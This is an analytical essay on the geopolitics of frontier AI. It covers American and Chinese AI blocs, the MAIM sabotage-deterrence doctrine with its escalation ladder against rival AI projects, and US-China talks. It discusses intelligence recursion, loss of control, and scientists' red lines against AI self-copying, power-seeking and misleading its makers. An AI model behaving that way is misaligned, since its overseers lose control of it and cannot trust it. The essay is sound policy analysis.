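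| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with more for approved data-centre operators and for governments that signed agreements with Washington |
| Third | About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To get more chips, operators in the second tier had to protect the chips against theft and diversion to China. They did not have to show that they were building safe AI, so the rule contained O'Keefe's third commitment and part of his second, but not his first.

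The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said that the rule would stifle American innovation and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more emphasis on selling American AI abroad. An executive order issued with it created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security tools and applications. The government can offer loans and guarantees to support the packages it selects. The plan still called for tight controls on exports to China and asked allies to adopt matching ones. If allies sold China what the United States withheld, Washington would consider tariffs or a rule that lets it restrict foreign goods made with American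 technology.

Pax Silica, a coalition for securing the AI supply chain, followed in December 2025. Its founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, signed a non-binding declaration, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement about expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). At a summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced a "Pax Pass" to speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

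On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed that they need to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups on five proposed topics, including supply chains and security.

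The signatories' obligations are slight. They promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own export rules, and they set no penalties and no common list of banned goods. Helberg had said in January that partners would have to adopt "very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will 'trust but verify' in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026), but the November text contains no such standards.

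It also lacks the signatures of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, though the strategy depends on both. TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reported that Taiwan had attended the June summit as a non-signatory.

Five of the nine countries that joined the United States in San Francisco had been in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has therefore widened its group of closest partners, partly by dropping the condition Amodei put first, that members be democracies. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies, but they have money and energy to invest in data centres. Pax Silica is a bloc of useful partners, without safety rules for frontier AI like those in "Chips for Peace".

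The American government has nevertheless begun asking countries to choose between its AI bloc and China's. In August 2026, Reuters described a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft says, as quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the department would send it, according to RTVI's *«Нельзя усидеть на двух стульях»*. By October the department was making the same point publicly, telling reporters that countries "can't be trusted partners" while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision.

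### How China gathers partners

China's framework is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which 29 governments founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard, in *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, that the two powers differ in tone because Washington already has a network of strong allies, whereas Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition. China therefore presents WAICO as open to all, and its embassy in Washington says that AI "should not be owned by major countries".

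A government can download an open-weight model and adapt it to a local language without depending on a foreign company for access. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model. The security scholar Takahiro Tsuchiya expects users even in Japan, one of Washington's closest allies, to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models do not have to beat the best American ones to change the global order, as long as they are useful and widely adopted.

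Beijing also finances infrastructure and projects abroad. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, found Chinese state grants and loans for activities that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients.

These offers weaken the bloc's bargain, because a country will not accept conditions for something it can download for free. The bloc's stronger lever is hardware. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes how Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could launch the first of its two national supercomputers, both of which run on Nvidia's H200 chips. The country is now building a data-centre complex that its AI minister says will hold 100,000 processors, including newer Nvidia models, at a planned cost of $10 billion.

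Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and in October it was still the only country in both. Chinese open models run on American chips, so a country gains most by taking the hardware from one side and some of the software from the other. Saudi Arabia, which has its own deal with Nvidia, is doing the same. An ultimatum from Washington to choose a side might win such countries over only if they value the American chips more than everything China provides.

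### Whether the race for a lead defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the strategy using two assumptions from the case for racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally and put survival first. If both are true, a state about to lose the race faces something like defeat in war, so it has reason to use sabotage or force before the leader finishes. The leader therefore has reason to hurry, which makes loss of control more likely. If the leader wins, the few people who command its superintelligence might be too powerful for any court or legislature to restrain, and the winner could lose the liberal democracy it was racing to protect.

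Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and that cooperation is both preferable and achievable. However, a state that expects the winner of the race to dominate it must be very sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, and few American officials have that much confidence in Beijing. Supporters of a bloc can therefore agree that mutual restraint would be best and still want a lead while they try to negotiate that restraint. Their position is weaker if pursuing the lead makes the negotiation fail.

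In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against American national security interests. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If nobody can control it, he argues, the first country to build it gains no power over its rival, and both lose. He would rather each government stopped its own companies from building such systems, out of self-interest, while the two countries compete over AI tools that people can control.

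Amodei and Tegmark disagree most about how long it will take to make superintelligence controllable. If that takes one year longer than building it, a bloc with a two-year lead can wait the extra year and still be ahead. If it takes twenty years longer, no plausible lead is long enough, and the bloc must either make an agreement with its rival or risk building a superintelligence it can't control. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the second possibility is a good reason not to rely on a lead alone.

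A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Helberg has described official American policy as doing "whatever it takes to win the AI race", according to New Kerala's *US Shifts AI Strategy*. No member has promised through Pax Silica to use any of the bloc's lead for caution. Washington has adopted the part of Amodei's strategy that creates a buffer, but has left it to the companies to use that buffer for safety, and they compete with each other as well as with China.

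### Provoking the rival

A bloc that seeks military superiority will alarm Beijing whatever it intends, which is an example of the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Denying chips to China may add to that danger, because China has less to lose from an invasion if it already cannot buy chips made in Taiwan.

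China can also retaliate without fighting. RTVI reports that it has already used its near-monopoly over critical minerals against the United States in their tariff dispute. Pax Silica is partly meant to reduce its members' dependence on Chinese supplies of those minerals.

Supporters reply that China would have competed anyway. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, seven years before Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips. This is good evidence that American restraint would not have ended the competition, but much weaker evidence that the controls have not intensified it. As its lead grew, the bloc might also face a reckless laggard like the one in Stafford and colleagues' model.

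### Depending on Washington

The strategy also requires allies to trust the United States with a technology they cannot build themselves. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Business Standard that, for countries such as the United Kingdom and Germany, access to advanced systems "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

American policy has given partners reasons to worry. In January 2025 Washington assigned most of the world to a second tier of access to advanced chips, then dropped the tiers in May. It left India out of Pax Silica at first, then welcomed it as a "co-founder" in February 2026 after a trade dispute had eased, according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*. Experts cited by Axios complain that officials have been improvising decisions about who may use advanced models. The United States has also licensed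 sales to China of the H200, the chip that powers the supercomputers of its partner Kazakhstan. Partners still stand to get better chips than China can buy, but Washington can change the size of that advantage at any time through its licensing decisions.

Relying on Chinese models carries similar risks to relying on American ones. Chinese companies could stop publishing open models, and RTVI cites a report that Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to China's leading models. A country that wants to stay near the frontier will depend on one of the two powers in some way, and for many countries the United States is the more familiar choice.

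That argument supports joining the American bloc, but not making membership exclusive. Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), but he doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the two powers. He asks why governments should bet on Trump's policies when those policies may not last. Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, says it is considering joining China's organisation as well. If it does, Washington will have to expel a founding member or let its other partners see that they can join both.

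## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A bloc with a growing lead gives its rival a reason to attack before the bloc finishes, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out. Supporters of deterrence think governments could use this danger to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) set out the idea in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so none would expect such an attempt to succeed.

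### Why a state would sabotage a rival

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It might build missile defences good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, or cyberweapons that could cripple a whole country. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no single weapon matters as much as the speed at which such a state could invent new ones.

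Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to that position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs its successor. A lead of a few months could then become decisive, as Aschenbrenner also argued. Much of the case for MAIM depends on a small lead growing in this way, which critics doubt would happen.

A rival could not rely on promises of good behaviour, such as an American assurance to Russia that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Russia would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system, so it would have a reason to stop the project whether or not it expected them to stay in control. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case to general readers, reverses the roles with a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken the American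 laboratories and Washington must decide how to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states have the means to carry out sabotage. Data centres for frontier AI cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on it, so they could get ready without first being convinced about superintelligence.

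Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from least to most serious. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then secretly interfere with the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and after that physically attack data centres. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival could avoid the next step at any point by backing down.

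### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. To make this less dangerous, they propose that governments tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to learn to distinguish projects aimed at dominance from data centres that only run consumer services. A state that fears sabotage might also agree to inspections, which would let its rival rely less on spies.

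Less intuitively, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage. They draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Each government accepted that its country would remain vulnerable, because a country safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. A heavily protected AI project would alarm rivals in a similar way, since its owner could pursue dominance without fear of interruption.

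MAIM is one of three parts of a larger strategy. The second is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their model weights, and safeguards would stop models from helping users build weapons. The third is competitiveness. States would keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would secure their own supplies of chips. MAIM therefore allows considerable competition, as long as no state seeks outright dominance.

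Nonproliferation and MAIM place conflicting demands on security. A laboratory that protects its weights from terrorists also becomes somewhat harder for a rival government to watch or disrupt. The two policies are compatible only if the protection is strong enough to stop a criminal gang but too weak to stop a superpower, and few companies would want to tell their customers that this was their goal.

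### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers could suffer a surprise attack and still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker. Strategists call this surviving force a secure second strike. As long as both sides have one, neither can gain by attacking first.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side tries to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
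| When the other side responds | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disrupts the project, with worse to follow if that fails |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is the timing of the response. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to carry one out.

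In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, attacks that states can trace to their source, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: that the means of retaliation survive an attack, that retaliation works, and that nobody loses control of the weapons.

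Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to stop a weapon from coming into existence. The threat of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They also aim for less than permanent peace. MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify.

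This answers the objections about tracing attacks and surviving them, but it makes the need for a clear red line more pressing. A government under MAD can wait until missiles are in the air, while a government that wants to stop an AI project must act on a forecast of what the project will become. Strategists usually distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which forestalls an imminent blow, from a preventive one, which removes a more distant danger. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption, but sabotage early enough to be reliable would often be preventive and therefore harder to justify.

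### When sabotage would pay

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would bring it dominance, D the loss to the other state if that happened, and s the chance that sabotage would stop it. Sabotage has a direct cost C and a chance e of starting a war, which would cost W. It is worthwhile when:

s × q × D > C + e × W

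Dividing both sides by s × D gives the lowest value of q at which a state should act. The table uses illustrative numbers, with C = 5 and W = 300 throughout.

| | Threshold for q if sabotage always works | Threshold for q if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| D = 100, e = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| D = 100, e = 0.02 (covert) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| D = 100, e = 0.3 (openly violent) | 0.95 | Never worthwhile |
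| D = 300, e = 0.1 (domination as bad as war) | 0.12 | 0.23 |

In the first case, a state whose method always works should attack once it thinks the project has a 35 per cent chance of bringing dominance. If the method works only half the time, the state must be 70 per cent sure. Covert sabotage needs much less certainty, so governments are most likely to use the lower steps of the ladder. A violent attack makes sense only if the attacker is almost certain of both the danger and its own success.

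The central assumption in Hendrycks and colleagues' case for MAIM is that domination by a rival threatens national survival and is therefore comparable to a war. A government that agreed would attack on fairly weak evidence, while one that expected domination to be unpleasant but bearable would hesitate, giving its rival less to fear.

The calculation also assumes that successful sabotage removes the danger permanently. If the rival could rebuild, an attack might remove only a third of the expected loss, and it would then never be worthwhile in the first case.

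### Whether anyone could see the red line

MAIM needs a red line, a point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at the intelligence recursion, when a huge number of AI systems in a rival country are designing the next generation without people. At that point, they argue, other states would be justified in disrupting the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects that this line comes dangerously late. It argues that there would be little time between ordinary AI programming, which everyone permits, and a decisive advantage. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

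In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what spies could learn. Chips, compute and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had improved their algorithms and needed less hardware than American companies. Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or that they might miss a new model design that brought China close to it.

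Even fairly good intelligence could leave a government unsure what to do. Suppose that 10 of every 100 large projects would give their owners dominance, and that an agency raises the alarm about roughly 80 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the rest. It would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so each alarm would have only a 31 per cent chance of being correct. That is below the 35 per cent needed to justify sabotage in the first case above, even if the sabotage is certain to work. If the agency halved its false alarms, the chance would rise to 47 per cent, which would justify reliable sabotage but not sabotage that works half the time. The agency would also miss 2 of the 10 dangerous projects.

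Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that these would reduce such errors. MIRI finds this circular, because the state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't observe without them. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

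Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. States could begin with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

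Vagueness does less harm when both sides can see what has happened, so the power grid is a weak comparison. Everybody would notice if the grid failed, but a government may not be able to tell whether engineers in a foreign laboratory are still directing their AI systems or only approving what the systems propose.

### Hidden projects, fast progress and copied weights

A rival might also make its project harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could train a model across many smaller sites or build data centres underground. Arnold adds that American frontier development is already spread over at least a dozen laboratories, often with several sites each. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories are lax about security and an open society places more limits on counterintelligence. If so, deterrence might not be mutual, because China could learn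 enough about American projects to threaten them while the United States would be guessing about Chinese ones.

In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM concedes that AI projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage. The defender argues that states that want to preserve this vulnerability could agree to keep their compute in a few large sites and disclose its location and use. This would help, but it would also turn MAIM into an arms-control agreement with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

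David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Even a few months would be tight if a government had to discover the recursion, convince itself that the evidence was sound, try a mild form of sabotage and wait to see whether the rival stopped. A government facing a fast recursion might feel that it had to start with severe sabotage instead of escalating gradually.

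Arnold thinks this time pressure could lead to a spiral. A state that is close to superintelligence expects its rival to attack, so it considers attacking first. The rival knows this and has a reason to move earlier still. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone stopped it might also be able to block the attack that was supposed to deter it. The most dangerous moment for both sides would be just before the project succeeded.

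Model weights are easy to copy, so destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if its developer has kept a copy elsewhere. MIRI points out that a developer whose training run went wrong could resume from the last good version. On the other hand, Wildeford and Delaney note that a rival who stole the weights could keep up with the leader and would have less to fear. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, calls such theft a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is also much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But it puts a dangerous system in the hands of two states instead of one, which makes loss of control and theft by others more likely.

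### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to "Superintelligence Strategy" within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND. They argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

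A second calculation shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that giving up is worth 0. Its rival will certainly attempt sabotage, which succeeds with probability s and costs the state an extra X in wasted money and further damage. Trying is worthwhile when:

(1 − s) × 100 > s × X

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a state. If sabotage works half the time, the state should try for the prize unless successful sabotage would do more than 100 in extra damage. If sabotage works nine times in ten, extra damage of just over 11 is enough to deter it. Reliable sabotage can therefore deter a state with little extra damage, but when sabotage is unreliable, the threat has to include something much worse than the loss of a project.

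MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Denial is usually more stable, and MIRI doubts that sabotage could provide it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments in an AI crisis, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, but the players had few of the inhibitions that real leaders would have.

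Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, say it can be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods than a full recursion to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning and hardened its project, other states would at least know what kind of rival they faced. These are real benefits, but slowing a race and learning more about it is less than the "mutual assured" in the name suggests.

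### The danger of escalation

Sabotage could itself start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might choose to risk American dominance instead. In the calculation above, where domination counts as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 300, sabotage stops being worthwhile once the chance of war passes about 32 per cent.

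Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the higher steps of the ladder. He says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja presumably think far fewer targets would need to be disabled, since they expect superintelligence to come from a small number of enormous data centres. Who is right depends on how concentrated frontier development remains, and an open threat against data centres would encourage states to spread them out.

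*Against racing to AGI* treats MAIM as a real alternative to racing but identifies a similar weakness. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government that wanted to stop a project would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting something close to a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that a frightened state with poor information might attack whether or not anyone had published a doctrine. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or copying the leader's work. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and that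 sabotage is self-defence.

They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine can still make it worse. Governments now regard training a large model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. MAIM would require them to change their minds about both. If they did, and superintelligence proved distant or less decisive than expected, they would have made attacks on civilian industry more acceptable with no benefit. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other so anxiously that it was bound to misread something.

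### Resilience or earlier red lines

MIRI, which has criticised MAIM, would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough compute to train a frontier model. Inspectors could observe these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and states would have years to respond. But states would give up many benefits of advanced AI along with the danger. MIRI connects this approach to a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The threat of force would then enforce an agreed rule, and a government would not have to decide alone when a rival had gone too far.

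RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by trying. Mazarr's version, also from RAND, is called "Resilient Equilibrium" and adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks involving AI. Dispersing, hiding and hardening data centres would bring the competition closer to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can gain from striking first.

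MAIM therefore requires leaving data centres vulnerable to sabotage, while resilience requires hardening them, and a government cannot choose between the two without knowing how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with progress in some fields well ahead of others and years of work before discoveries turn into weapons or products. No single project would then be worth starting a war over, and hardening would remove the temptation to do so. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, hardening would instead protect the one project that could leave every other state defenceless.

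Neither side can settle this in advance, and each would be badly exposed if it guessed wrong. There is also no neutral policy, because companies will protect their data centres from criminals and hostile agents whatever strategists recommend, and under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a rival could read that ordinary precaution as preparation for a bid for dominance. To make a denial credible, a government would have to let the rival see some of what was inside the data centres.

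## The case for limited agreements between competitors

Supporters of limited agreements would start with problems that governments can solve without opening their data centres to a rival. If an AI agent from a Californian company was found in a Chinese power station's computers, both governments would want Beijing to learn quickly that nobody had sent it. They could set up a way to communicate this without agreeing on who leads in AI or whether either should slow down.

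Supporters also expect rivals to keep small agreements, because neither gains much by breaking them. Suppose that a system of accident warnings is worth 1 a year to each government, and that each government values every year at 80 per cent of the year before. The system is then worth 5 in total, so a government would give it up only for an immediate gain of more than 5. Hiding an embarrassing accident is seldom worth that much. Secretly exceeding a cap on training could be worth far more, and a state that gained a permanent lead that way would no longer need its rival's cooperation.

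Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports, but he thinks Trump has more leeway to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA.

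### Research that rivals could share

Scientists from rival countries already work together on AI. In "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?", Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask which areas of safety research rival states could work on together without harming national security. They consider whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opening to harm the other, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Of the areas they examine, they find verification mechanisms and shared protocols the most suitable.

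Verification mechanisms are tools for checking claims about AI, such as a device that confirms how long a group of chips has been training a model without copying the model. Both sides would have to examine such a tool before trusting it, so there is little point in keeping its design secret. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as one for deciding when to stop a test. Two laboratories can follow the same procedure without revealing anything about their models to each other.

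Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains hazardous questions, and the results would show a rival how capable the model is. Shared infrastructure, such as digital identifiers that show whom an agent is working for, is risky because a weakness hidden in code that both countries run could let one side into the other's systems. Sharing safety research can also help a rival improve its models. Training models on human preferences, for example, began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful to customers.

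Some leading scientists have already agreed on more than their governments have. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and misleading its makers about its ability or tendency to do any of these. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies, including through model registration and agreed warning signs that would trigger action. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that states could verify.

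These statements show that experts in both countries can agree on what is dangerous. They are weaker evidence that governments can agree, since the scientists gave up nothing by signing. The break-in at Hugging Face, two years after the Beijing meeting, was close to the danger the scientists had described, so their agreement was not enough to prevent it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* notes. In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the delegations issued no joint statement.

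That November, Joe Biden met Xi for the last time as president, in Lima. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which China had never said before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House text also included a call for care in developing military AI, and Báo Gia Lai reports that the Chinese summary contained the same position. The promise required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons and they set up no means of checking, but both governments put it on record.

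The next step came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two sides had narrowed the AI agenda to three risks, the first being unexpected failures or loss of control, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Both were also worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). On 19 May the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The dialogue had plenty of mistrust to overcome. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

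In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other. On 24 September, the day the leaders met, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. Xi said at the White House that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). City News Service's *Xi Calls for Stable, Constructive China-US Ties*, a Chinese account of the same day, reports that Trump backed stronger cooperation on AI.

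The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House account, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the Chinese account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
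| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Most of these differences are trivial, but the name could matter later. The White House said the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If American officials began using the term in its older sense, for systems far beyond human ability, the two texts would cover very different incidents.

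The two governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent emphasised practical matters, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

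When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific on American television the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, more narrowly, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

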